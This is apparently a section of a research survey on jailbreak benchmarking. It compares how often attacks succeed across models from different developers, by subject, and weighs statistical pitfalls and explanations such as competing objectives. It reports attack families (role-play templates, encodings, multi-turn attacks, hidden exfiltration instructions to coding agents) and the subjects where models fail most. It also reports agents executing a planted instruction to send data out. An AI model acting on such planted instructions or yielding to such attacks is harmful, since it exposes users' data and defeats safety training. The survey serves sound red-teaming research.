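With a probability of 0.2 on 500 prompts and 0 on the rest, M is 0.1, V is 0.01, and the lift is 2.

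Splitting prompts into two groups is crude. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods for analysing tests, gives each prompt its own difficulty. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each language model m has a safety score θ, each prompt j has a difficulty b, and

P(m fails on j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_m − b_j)).

Difficulty here means difficulty for the language model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that a high value means even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely, so the 500 prompts that are easier to break would have high values of b. A model with θ = 2 fails 5% of the time on a prompt with b = −1 and 50% of the time on one with b = 2. Two such models would both fail 0.2% of the time on the first prompt and 25% on the second.

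To remove the effect of difficulty, a researcher fits the scores and difficulties to the results of many models. For each prompt, the fitted values give the probability that A and B both fail if nothing else connects them. The sum of these probabilities is the new expected overlap, which replaces a × b / N in the lift calculation. For a correlation, the researcher subtracts the predicted probability of failure from each actual result and correlates A's remainders with B's.

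The Rasch model is a reasonable first approximation. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, repeatedly fitted it to 50 models and used it to predict the ASR of 29 others from their answers to a few prompts. With five prompts, the predictions were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Adding the similarity of the models' answers and the ASR on those five prompts reduced the error to 10.8 points.

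But the Rasch model assumes that all prompts separate safer models from less safe ones equally sharply. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models, and the data contradicted it on all eight. Within each benchmark, the sharpness varied roughly tenfold. They instead use a two-parameter model, which multiplies θ − b by a separate sharpness value for each prompt. Two weak models will both fail on a sharply separating prompt more often than the Rasch model predicts, so they will seem to share a particular weakness when they are only weak overall.

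However, the two-parameter model needs results from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their results into two halves and fitted each half separately. On the benchmark AdvBench, the 25 prompts with the highest estimated sharpness in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. A study of five or six companies' models can't estimate sharpness well, so it may have to use the Rasch model instead.

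Chang and colleagues removed difficulty in another way, using prompts that combine known requests with known attack templates. For each model, they estimated the strength of every template and the difficulty of every request, then subtracted both from the failure rates. The remaining correlation reflects particular combinations of template and request. This adjustment increased the difference in correlation between model pairs that share a pretraining run and those that don't from 0.210 to 0.525. Shared difficulty had made the less closely related models look more alike than they were.

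Adjusting for prompt difficulty can hide a weakness that all models share. If every company's safety training neglects the same subject, every model will fail on it, and the Rasch model will classify those prompts as difficult. Adjusted overlap shows only whether two models are more alike than models in general, so researchers looking for an industry-wide gap need to examine the most difficult prompts and ask why so many models fail on them. With results from only two models, they can't separate difficulty from resemblance.

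### Concentration in a few themes

Two companies' models may also fail on the same themes without failing on the same prompts. Concentration measures how far a model's failures cluster in a few themes:

concentration = top themes' share of failures / top themes' share of prompts.

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 60 of those failures fall in three themes that contain 200 of the prompts. Those themes have 60% of the failures and 20% of the prompts, so the concentration is 3, meaning the model fails three times as often on those themes as on the test as a whole.

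Dividing a category's share of failures by its share of prompts corrects for uneven test sets. In the set that Helm and colleagues used, three of the twelve categories (violence, cybercrime and hate speech) contain 1,079 of the 2,622 prompts, or 41%. A model that failed at the same rate in every category would have 41% of its failures in those three, which gives a concentration of 1.

Choosing the top themes after seeing the failures also makes the failures look more concentrated than they are. If 100 failures are spread at random across 20 themes of equal size, any three themes chosen in advance will contain about 15 of them, but the three with the most failures will contain about 25. To avoid this, a researcher can find the worst themes for one company's models and then measure how concentrated another company's failures are in those themes. A value well above 1 would be good evidence of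 a shared theme, provided the failures are real.

### How unrelated models come to look alike

The cases below are invented. Each has 1,000 prompts and two models with no particular weakness in common.

| Case | Failures per model | Shared | Expected by chance | Lift | Jaccard | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| All failures fall among 500 easier prompts | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
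| 100 of the prompts had already broken older models | 95 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Both models' acceptable answers to the same 100 prompts count as failures | 200 | 110 | 40 | 2.75 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Both models fail on 90% of prompts | 900 | 810 | 810 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |

No single measure protects against all of these sources of inflation. Lift stays at 1 when both models fail on nearly everything, but it is the measure most affected by a mix of easy and difficult prompts. The Jaccard index is less affected by that mix, but it rises when both models fail on nearly everything.

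### Errors by the judge

A judge creates false overlap when it makes the same mistakes on both models. Helm and colleagues show how common such mistakes can be by applying two judges to 79 models' answers to 493 prompts. A keyword judge counted any answer of at least ten characters as a jailbreak unless it contained one of 30 refusal phrases, which gave a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 0.513. A language model judged whether each answer gave substantive help, which gave a mean of 0.226. Two models with average ASRs would share about 130 failures by chance under the keyword judge and 25 under the language model.

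The two judges ranked the models in a similar order (rank correlation 0.87), and Helm and colleagues conclude that their results hold under either judge. That conclusion is fair for overall ASR, but overlap depends on which prompts each model fails on, and two judges can agree on the ranking while disagreeing about many prompts.

Chang and colleagues compared their judge with human labels. The judge found 97.7% of the failures, but only 52.8% of the answers it labeled as failures were actual failures. Correcting for this lowered the mean failure rate of their 150 models from 0.528 to 0.278.

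They also measured how the judge affects overlap, using 1,200 answers from four models. Pairs that shared a pretraining run correlated at 0.773 under the judge's labels and 0.635 under human labels. The other pairs correlated at 0.570 and 0.479, respectively. The judge therefore made the models in both kinds of pair look more alike. Part of the difference may come from inconsistent human labels, which lower correlations. For example, one of the two people labelled 322 answers as compliant but harmless, and the other labelled only 114 that way.

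Using a language model as the judge can introduce a different bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to general knowledge and reasoning questions, and each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The effect remained after they controlled for accuracy. They didn't test jailbreaks, but a similar bias there could give models that resemble the judge the same false results.

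The choice of judge may affect which benchmarks seem to belong together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their eight benchmarks fall into three groups: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. All four refusal strictness benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and the two contextual harm benchmarks are the only ones that use string matching. The groups may reflect real differences in behaviour, but the scoring could explain part of the pattern.

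Saban tested three agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands) on programming tasks with a hidden instruction to send data to an outside server. With one family of attacks, the judge reported success rates of 73%, 96% and 100%, but the agents had only described or simulated sending the data. Anyone relying on the judge would have wrongly concluded that models from two companies shared a severe weakness. With another family of attacks, the judge reported no successes against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had carried out the instruction in 30% of attempts.

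To check for judge error, researchers can have people label a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them. They should then use these labels to recalculate both the ASR and the overlap. They can also use a second automated judge to find the answers that most need checking. In one audit by Chang and colleagues, the main judge was correct about 40% of the time when a second judge disagreed with it, and more than 91% of the time when they agreed. For agents, researchers can check the logs to see what happened.

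### Prompts that had already broken other models

Researchers often build test sets from jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are jailbreaks of this kind and break each new model half of the time, while the other 900 break it 5% of the time. Each model then fails on about 95 prompts, and two unrelated models would share about 27 of them on average, which gives a lift of 3. Within each group of prompts, the lift is 1.

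Selecting prompts based on how the compared models performed can have the opposite effect. Suppose two unrelated models each fail on 100 prompts, 10 of which are the same. If the researcher keeps only the 190 prompts that broke at least one model, about 53 shared failures would be expected by chance. The lift falls to 0.19, and the models seem to have opposite weaknesses. Saban applied this kind of filter by selecting tasks that a leading model had failed.

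Finding the same theme in several test sets doesn't necessarily confirm it either, because many sets reuse the same requests. MultiBreak, the source of Helm and colleagues' prompts, covers 154 of the 155 requests they count in HarmBench and 42 of the 43 in another benchmark, JailbreakBench.

Published jailbreaks also end up in safety training data, where they can teach several companies' models to refuse the same prompts. Chang and colleagues found overlaps between their test prompts and their own training data and removed 240 prompts. Otherwise, their models might have agreed more often simply because they had all seen the same examples.

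To check for selection effects, a researcher can record which model each prompt first broke and calculate the overlap separately for prompts written without testing them on any model. If the lift is high only when the two sets are combined, the mix of prompts explains it. Choosing the prompts that most often broke model A and then testing them on B causes a similar problem, since some of them broke A by luck. Chang and colleagues avoided this by using half of A's answers to choose the prompts and the other half to measure A's failure rate.

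### Differences in company policy

Companies set their own rules, so a test may also count an answer as a failure when the model's developer allows it, as some may with swearing or general medical advice. If two companies allow something the test treats as harmful, their models will seem to share a weakness. If only one does, its model will seem to have a distinct weakness because the companies chose different rules.

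Such prompts can make up a good part of a test. In Helm and colleagues' set, 297 of the 2,622 prompts fall under "unlicensed advice", meaning medical, legal and financial advice given without qualification. Two models that freely answered these would share up to 297 failures, even if neither company had wanted its model to refuse.

A model that always answers a plain request may be allowed to, or its training may have a gap, and its behaviour alone can't show which. Researchers therefore need to compare the prompts with each company's published policy before testing, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with OpenAI's policy for ten political prompts. They can mark each prompt as forbidden, allowed or unclear for each company, then calculate overlap only for prompts that both companies forbid. If a theme disappears once the other prompts are excluded, it came from the companies' rules.

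Some models are also more permissive in general. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Including such harmless requests in a test shows how readily each model refuses anything suspicious. If two models rarely refuse either kind of request, their shared failures may come from low caution in general rather than a weakness on the same subjects.

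### Models that fail on nearly everything

Two models that each fail on 900 of the same 1,000 prompts must share at least 800 failures, however different they are. Their Jaccard index will be at least 0.8, which researchers could easily mistake for a strong resemblance. Lift can make a strong resemblance look weak, because it can't rise above 1.11 at these failure rates. For example, if we swap failures and refusals in the earlier 1,000-prompt example, the models share 860 failures and 60 of their 100 refusals each. The correlation is still 0.56, but the lift is only 1.06.

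Even a fairly safe model can have a high failure rate if the test is difficult or if a request counts as a failure when any of hundreds of attempts succeeds. In Saban's test of 363 ordinary conversations, the largest cluster contained 162 on which all five models failed. Those conversations can't be used to tell which models are most alike.

In item response theory, the information a prompt provides about differences between models is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of failure. A prompt with a 99% failure rate gives about one twenty-fifth as much information as an equally discriminating prompt with a 50% failure rate.

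Researchers can check for inflated overlap by publishing the measured overlap alongside the lowest and highest values possible at the models' failure rates. When most attacks succeed, they can also calculate the overlap of refusals, which are rarer and more informative than failures. Making fewer attempts per request may also lower failure rates enough to show differences between the models.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which every model had the same result, since these can't distinguish models. For research on shared weaknesses, it would be better to set these prompts aside and read them, because some of the ones that break every company's model may point to a common gap in training.

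## Do the same kinds of request get through in models from different developers?

Six tests published since mid-2025 measured how models from several developers handle different kinds of harmful request. Requests for medical, legal or financial advice got through relatively often in all three tests that give a rate for them, but the tests agree on little else. Hate speech has the highest failure rate in one test and one of the lowest in another, and results for privacy vary just as widely. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the prompts and from averages that combine strong and weak models.

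### Which models does a pooled rate describe?

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI. Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts, some of which Cisco's researchers had chosen because they often succeed. The models were tested without the filters that a finished product might add. Conley and Chang took the success labels from an earlier stage of Cisco's evaluation and didn't recheck them.

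Hate speech had the highest attack success rate of any content type, at 27.53%, followed by profanity at 26.46% and specialized advice at 23.18%. Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn failures are "concentrated, not distributed" and recommend working first on the content types where models are weakest.

These rates pool all 15 models, which differ enormously:

| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Successful prompts out of 2,006 |
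|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91% | 1,302 |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.61% | 1,276 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.15% | 685 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 23.98% | 481 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 363 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.74% | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 44 |

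The six weakest models account for roughly 80% to 90% of all successful prompts, and Amazon's three models account for more than half. The pooled ranking therefore mostly shows which subjects get through in models from Amazon, xAI and Google. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on only 44 prompts, too few to affect the ranking, so its weakest subject could be different from the pooled one. Five models failing on every hate speech prompt would be enough to produce a pooled rate of 27.53%, even if the other ten never failed.

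The pooled failures aren't very concentrated in particular subjects either. About a fifth of all prompts succeeded. Hate speech prompts succeeded about 1.4 times as often as average, and specialized advice prompts about 1.2 times as often. Framing made a larger difference than subject, since prompts with the most successful type of framing succeeded 37.50% of the time.

Conley and Chang also tested the models in conversations, where the weakest models differed from those in single prompts. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had an ASR of 88.30% and Gemini 3 Pro 73.35%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest, at 7.89%. If each model faced about the same number of attacks, Amazon's share of the successes fell to about 16%, and the two Grok settings and Gemini accounted for half. A subject could therefore rank higher in conversations than in single prompts only because another company's models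 contribute most to the average.

Among subjects with at least 50 attacks, the multi-turn ASR ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats (2 of 54) to 61.33% for murder (46 of 75). Most of these subjects had about five attacks per model, or roughly one conversation, since the average conversation contained 4.8 attacks. Conley and Chang rightly warn that this is too little data to rank subjects for any single model.

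If each of the 15 models faced five attacks, the 46 successes for murder must have come from at least ten models and at least three developers. That is better evidence of a shared weakness than the hate speech rate, which five models could have produced. But the result doesn't extend to violence in general, because bomb threats are also a violent subject and rank at the opposite end from murder.

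### Do models from each developer refuse the same subjects?

Ranking subjects separately for each model helps show whether models are weak on the same ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how models word their refusals, but it also reports each model's refusal rate in 14 hazard categories. It covers 12 models from six developers. Four of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which gives 16 sets of results.

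Their 200 prompts are mostly plain requests: 132 base prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 68 messages that people had typed to chatbots. Some of those messages may contain a user's own jailbreak, but Li and colleagues didn't add any. The study therefore shows how models respond to mostly undisguised requests, but not which subjects models would be more likely to help with if an attacker disguised the request. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and it agreed with people about whether a model had complied in 95 of 100 sampled answers.

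The models refused 77% of the prompts overall. They refused prompts about specialized advice least (47%) and prompts about violent crimes most (about 95%). The table gives refusal rates in percent for one model from each developer and the average of all 16 sets.

| Category | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4.20 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
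| Violent crimes | 100 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 100 | 93 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 91 |
| Privacy | 80 | 90 | 89 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 86 |
| Hate | 87 | 83 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 74 | 78 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 89 | 50 | 75 | 86 | 67 | 57 | 71 |
| Defamation | 83 | 92 | 17 | 83 | 42 | 42 | 70 |
| Specialized advice | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 47 |

Specialized advice was the least refused category in 11 of the 16 sets, including at least one set from every developer except Google. If the least refused category in each set were picked at random from the 14, it would be specialized advice in only about one set. Unlike Cisco's pooled rates, this result can't be explained by a few weak models. It also doesn't depend on how many models each developer contributed, because averaging by developer first gives almost the same rate (48%).

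The exceptions differ between developers. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 50% of requests about indiscriminate weapons, a smaller share than for specialized advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 17% of requests for defamation, which was also the category Llama 3.1 70B refused least often.

Some of these exceptions are based on very few prompts. Half of the 14 categories, including indiscriminate weapons, contain only ten prompts each, so one answer can change a model's rate in those categories by ten percentage points. The rates also exclude requests that a company's filter blocked before the model could answer. For Opus 4.6, the filter blocked six of the 200 prompts. If several of those six were about weapons, users of the product would have received help with well under half of the weapons requests.

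As a rough summary of the full table, the refusal rates of the six models above have an average pairwise correlation of 0.43 across all 14 categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B are the most alike, at 0.67, while GPT-5.3 and Llama 3.1 70B have a correlation of about zero. Excluding the specialized advice category lowers the average to 0.32.

These correlations suggest a modest similarity in the subjects that models refuse. About a quarter of that similarity comes from one category. The small number of prompts adds noise, which probably makes the models look less alike than they are. Even so, saying that these models refuse requests about violent crimes more often than requests for professional advice describes them much better than any detailed ranking of the subjects in between.

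### A subject on which all 20 models did badly

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) found a subject on which every model failed more than half the time. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool the study introduces, so this too is a vendor's own test. The study tested 20 models from ten developers in May and June 2025, and most of those models now have successors.

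The tool generated 25 prompts for each of ten written policies. Contreras removed 24 that the tool had scored inconsistently, which left 226. Most were direct questions with no attack template. The tool also rated the answers, and its ratings matched a human rater's on 93% of a sample of 226. The table shows the percentage of answers it marked unsafe.

| Domain | Average unsafe | Safest model | Least safe model |
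|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and impersonation | 75.7% | 54.5% | 90.9% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 46.2% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| Sexually explicit content | 40.0% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Child and animal abuse | 25.0% | 4.3% | 56.5% |
| Copyright | 23.4% | 0% | 72.7% |
| Self-harm | 20.5% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Illegal activities | 15.4% | 0% | 48.0% |
| Hate speech and bias | 8.9% | 0% | 31.8% |
| Malicious use | 8.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
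| Misinformation | 4.3% | 0% | 22.7% |

All 20 models gave unsafe answers more often on privacy than on self-harm, illegal activities, hate speech, malicious use or misinformation. Even the safest model on privacy gave unsafe answers to 54.5% of the privacy prompts, and no model had a rate that high in any of the other five domains. The result therefore can't be explained by a few weak models raising the average.

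Contreras calls privacy and impersonation an industry-wide weakness. But his policy forbids attributing invented content to real people, and one of the prompts asked for song lyrics presented as part of Adele's next album. He acknowledges that developers may regard such requests as creative or satirical. The 20 models clearly behave alike, but this may be because their developers allow such requests.

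In Li and colleagues' test, by contrast, models refused 86% of the privacy prompts, making privacy one of the best-protected subjects. Differences between the models tested can't easily explain this gap, because Contreras also tested models from every developer in Li and colleagues' test except Alibaba, which makes Qwen. More likely, the two tests used "privacy" to describe different kinds of request.

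Contreras's advice domain raises a similar question about policy, because a model could pass by adding a clear disclaimer. Some of the failures may therefore be sensible answers that lacked a warning. For sexual content, he also gave the tool extra instructions to write more explicit and challenging prompts, which may have moved that domain up the ranking.

### How much does the subject matter?

Contreras's published statistics also show how much of the variation in safety scores comes from the subject and how much from the model. An analysis of variance compares the differences between groups with the differences inside them and summarizes the result in a number called F. The share of the variation that lies between the groups is

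share = (d₁ × F) / (d₁ × F + d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups and scores. For the ten domains, F is 37.37, with d₁ = 9 and d₂ = 190. The subject therefore accounts for 64% of the variation. For the 20 models, F is 1.68, with d₁ = 19 and d₂ = 180, so the model accounts for 15%. The remaining 21% is a mixture of chance and particular weaknesses, such as one model doing unusually badly on copyright.

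Without privacy, the subject's share drops from 64% to 42%. The same calculation on Li and colleagues' table gives 38% for the subject and 31% for the model. Chance could produce much of the remaining 31%, because there are so few prompts per category.

So in both tests, excluding the disputed privacy domain, about two fifths of the variation comes from some subjects being harder or easier for most models. This shared pattern is substantial, but two models can still have different weak subjects, as the correlations in Li and colleagues' table suggest.

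However, neither test used many disguised prompts. An attacker can try again after a refusal, and the subjects on which a model most reliably refuses plain requests may not be the ones on which it best resists attacks.

### Requests that break eight of ten models

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models from eight developers on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests, using an automated attack that runs over several turns. Seventy-nine requests succeeded against at least eight models, and 19 succeeded against all ten. Young concludes that most of the requests are "universally exploitable".

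That is limited evidence of a shared weakness, because six of the models failed on between 96% and 100% of the requests, and the other four failed on 78%, 73%, 55% and 42%. With rates this high, most requests would succeed against at least eight models even if the models failed independently of one another.

The ten rates show how many. If the models failed independently, the probability that a request broke all ten would be

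1.00 × 1.00 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.78 × 0.73 × 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.12.

The probability that exactly one model held out is 0.353, and the probability that exactly two did is 0.352. The three probabilities add up to 0.826, or about 83 requests out of 100.

| Requests that broke | Expected if models failed independently | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 12 | 19 |
| At least eight models | 83 | 79 |
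| Five models or fewer | 0.2 | 3 |

The 79 requests are therefore no evidence of a common weakness, since independent failures would have produced slightly more. The other two rows do suggest that some requests are easier or harder for models in general. Chance would produce 19 or more requests that break all ten models only about 3% of the time, and three or more requests that break at most five models less than once in a thousand tests.

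Young also reports results by subject, although no subject stands out as weaker in models that fail on almost everything. MiniMax M2 shows the clearest contrast, failing on 10% of the violence requests and 70% of the privacy requests. Young suggests that some models may have had safety training aimed at particular subjects.

Each of those two categories contains only ten requests, and MiniMax M2 failed on one request in one category and seven in the other. If it were equally weak in both, a gap that large would appear about 2% of the time. But the paper highlights a striking pair out of the ten that five categories allow, and a gap that large is more likely to appear by chance somewhere among ten pairs than in any single pair. The result is consistent with category-specific training but is only weak evidence for it.

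The judge also adds some uncertainty. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged most of the answers and was one of the ten models tested. A second judge agreed with it on 78.8% of 500 sampled conversations, and Young says the reported rates may be slightly too high.

### Do disguised prompts change the ranking?

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) expanded each of its original harmful requests into roughly 600 attack prompts and tried them on seven models, including models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In every model, the attacks succeeded most often on crimes and illegal activities, second most often on harm and misuse, and least often on explicit content.

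All seven models had the same order at the top and bottom of the ranking, which is good evidence of a shared pattern. The order held even though the models differed greatly in overall safety. For example, the attack success rate for harm and misuse ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%.

The order varied more from model to model for narrower subjects. On average, requests about digital crimes got through most often, followed by those about sex-related crimes, controlled items, financial crimes and violent crimes. Several of these categories started from fewer than ten original requests. Generating 600 versions of each gives a very precise estimate for those few requests but adds little information about the rest of the subject.

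*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested models on the same subjects with and without jailbreaks, which makes it possible to see how an attack changes the order. Its results for Qwen3-Max, one of Alibaba's models, were:

| Subject | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| Physical and psychological harm | 0% | 13.2% |
| Illegal activities | 0% | 12.4% |
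| Hate | 0% | 11.2% |
| Misinformation | 0% | 8.0% |
| Sexual content and minors | 0% | 3.6% |

Five of the six subjects look equally safe when the requests are plain, but under attack the highest rate among those five is more than three times the lowest. A model's refusals of plain requests can therefore hide differences between subjects that appear when the requests are disguised.

The benchmark also shows that rankings by subject are least informative about the safest models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no unsafe answers to the plain requests, and the Claude models had negligible failure rates under attack. A model that almost never fails on a test has no weakest subject there, so the rankings, as in Cisco's pooled results, mainly describe models that fail more often.

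Even models from the same developer can be weak against different kinds of request. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks on Opus 4.8 worked best for operational and technical requests, whereas Fable 5 was weakest on informational requests and Fable 5.1 on requests where persuasion helped. A difference between two companies' models therefore isn't necessarily due to the developer.

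### The rankings side by side

The next table shows how often requests on the same broad subject got through in four tests. For Li and colleagues, the figure is the share of answered requests that models didn't refuse, averaged over the 16 sets. The ForesightSafety Bench column covers only Qwen3-Max.

| Subject | Li and colleagues, mostly plain requests | Contreras, mostly plain requests | Conley and Chang, single-turn attacks | *ForesightSafety Bench*, under attack |
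|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | 53% | 46% | 23% | – |
| Sexual content | 29% | 40% | – | 4% |
| Hate speech | 22% | 9% | 28% | 11% |
| Copyright | 17% | 23% | – | – |
| Privacy | 14% | 76% | – | 18% |
| Self-harm | 9% | 21% | – | – |

The prompts, judges and models all differ, so rates can't be compared directly across columns. The order of subjects within each column is more useful. Both Contreras and Li et al. cover all six subjects, and their orders have a rank correlation of only 0.2. Without privacy, the correlation rises to 0.7. Five subjects are too few for a firm conclusion, but that one disputed category seems to cause most of the disagreement between these two tests.

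**Professional advice** recurs most clearly across the three tests, which used different prompts and judges. It ranked first of 14 categories in Li and colleagues' test, second of ten in Contreras's and third among Cisco's content types. Most of the individual models in Li and colleagues' test were also weakest on this subject.

The pattern is real, but company policies could explain it as easily as a shared gap in safety training, since a developer may well want its model to answer questions about health or money.

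Failure rates on **privacy** depend heavily on the test. Privacy has the highest failure rate in Contreras's results and in Qwen3-Max's, but one of the lowest in Li and colleagues'. Contreras's privacy domain includes invented quotations and lyrics by celebrities, which many developers probably allow. Anyone claiming that models share a weakness on privacy would need to specify which requests they mean, and a test of requests to find or expose private individuals would be more convincing.

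**Hate speech** also ranks differently across tests. It ranks first for failures in Cisco's test, near the middle for Li and colleagues and for Qwen3-Max, and among the best-protected domains for Contreras. Cisco's deliberately difficult prompts and the large share of failures from Amazon's models could both have raised its position. The other tests don't suggest that hate speech is the main weak point of models in general.

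**Crime** is too broad a label to rank. Models refused about 95% of plain requests about violent crimes, the clearest shared strength in any of these tests. But under attack, crimes and illegal activities were the weakest broad category for all seven models in *How I Aligned Your Model*. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can handle plain requests safely and still be clearly weak against disguised ones. Qwen3-Max gave unsafe answers to none of the plain requests about illegal activities, but to 12.4% of them under attack.

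Cybercrime and fraud follow a similar pattern. Digital crimes had the highest average ASR of the narrower categories in *How I Aligned Your Model*, and financial crimes had the fourth highest. Yet Contreras's malicious use domain, which includes phishing, scams and fraud, had the second-lowest failure rate of the ten domains. His prompts were mostly direct, and models readily recognize a direct request for a phishing email. His test didn't measure whether they recognize the same request inside an attack template.

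The pattern is reversed for **sexual content**, which is among the three weakest subjects in both tests of mostly plain requests but the strongest in both tests of disguised prompts. This may be because the plain tests include mild erotica and questions about sex, which some developers allow, while the category in ForesightSafety Bench also covers sexual content involving minors, which every developer is strict about. The attacks may also work less well on this subject. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same models the same sexual requests in plain and disguised form.

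## Does shared training explain why models fail on the same prompts?

Models from different developers tend to be weak on some of the same subjects, and some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. Researchers have proposed at least five possible causes, in safety training, pretraining or the prompts. The right remedy depends on the cause. If every company's safety data has the same gap, each company can fill it, but a weakness from pretraining may remain even after companies add new safety data.

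### Five explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about which models should fail together.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Companies' safety data leaves out the same cases | Models fail most on cases that their data rarely covers, and new safety data changes which prompts get through |
| Safety goals conflict with a model's other goals, or safety training covers less ground than the model's abilities | The same broad kinds of attack work on every company's models, though the best template may differ |
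| Models represent text in similar ways internally | The more alike two models' representations are, the more jailbreaks they share |
| Companies train on other models' outputs | A model fails where the model it learned from fails |
| Some prompts are hard for any model to refuse | Unrelated models fail on the same prompts, and most of the overlap disappears after adjusting for difficulty |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The last explains less than the others because it leaves open why a prompt is hard. The request may be ambiguous, the template may be confusing, or every company's safety data may lack similar prompts.

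*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found that models failed more often on kinds of harm that were rare in their training data. But this finding comes from one set of training data, so it can't show that several companies have the same gaps in their safety data.

### Conflicting goals and narrow safety training

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict, so that refusing would break an instruction the model has learned to follow. The conflict is part of the training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an earlier model whose training method GPT-4 inherited, to be safe while also penalizing it for moving too far from its base model. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that making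 models larger wouldn't remove the problem.

Wei and colleagues called the other reason mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form that its safety training never included. Larger models can be more vulnerable because they understand more of these forms. When the researchers wrote requests in one text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of them and mostly failed to understand the rest. GPT-4 understood the encoding better and gave harmful answers to 34%.

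Both reasons should apply to any company that trains models this way. Wei and colleagues tested 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety tests. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model.

Individual attacks carried over less well. Eight of the 28 attacks worked on at least half of the requests with GPT-4, but four of those never worked on Claude. Across all 28, the published success rates for the two models have a correlation of about 0.58. That is a fair amount of overlap for models from different companies, although several of the attacks combine the same techniques, so they aren't 28 independent tests.

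The models' results differed most on role-play templates. The strongest template worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play, and Claude refused even a harmless request in these templates. Other kinds of attack still worked on it. Safety training can apparently block one family of templates without fixing the wider weakness. If so, two companies' models could fail for the same underlying reason but on few of the same prompts.

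The explanation is hard to test because almost any successful jailbreak can count as a conflict between goals or as a gap in safety training. Wei and colleagues altered some attacks to remove the conflict. One attack had worked on 25% of the requests with GPT-4, but the altered version worked on none, which suggests that the conflict mattered. Still, Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't published how they trained their models.

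### Similar internal representations

Language models turn prompts into lists of numbers called representations. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examined whether models with similar representations are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. It compared 20 open models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

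Every model answered each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times. The prompts combined 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak strategies. A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (both harmful and helpful). A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers. Angell and colleagues counted a prompt as successful on the second model if any of that model's answers scored at least 0.5.

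To measure similarity, they used 10,000 harmless instructions, so that the models' refusals wouldn't affect the result. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest representations in each model. The similarity of two models is

similarity = neighbours found in both models / neighbours found in either model.

If the two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every instruction, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5, which would require about 67 shared neighbours.

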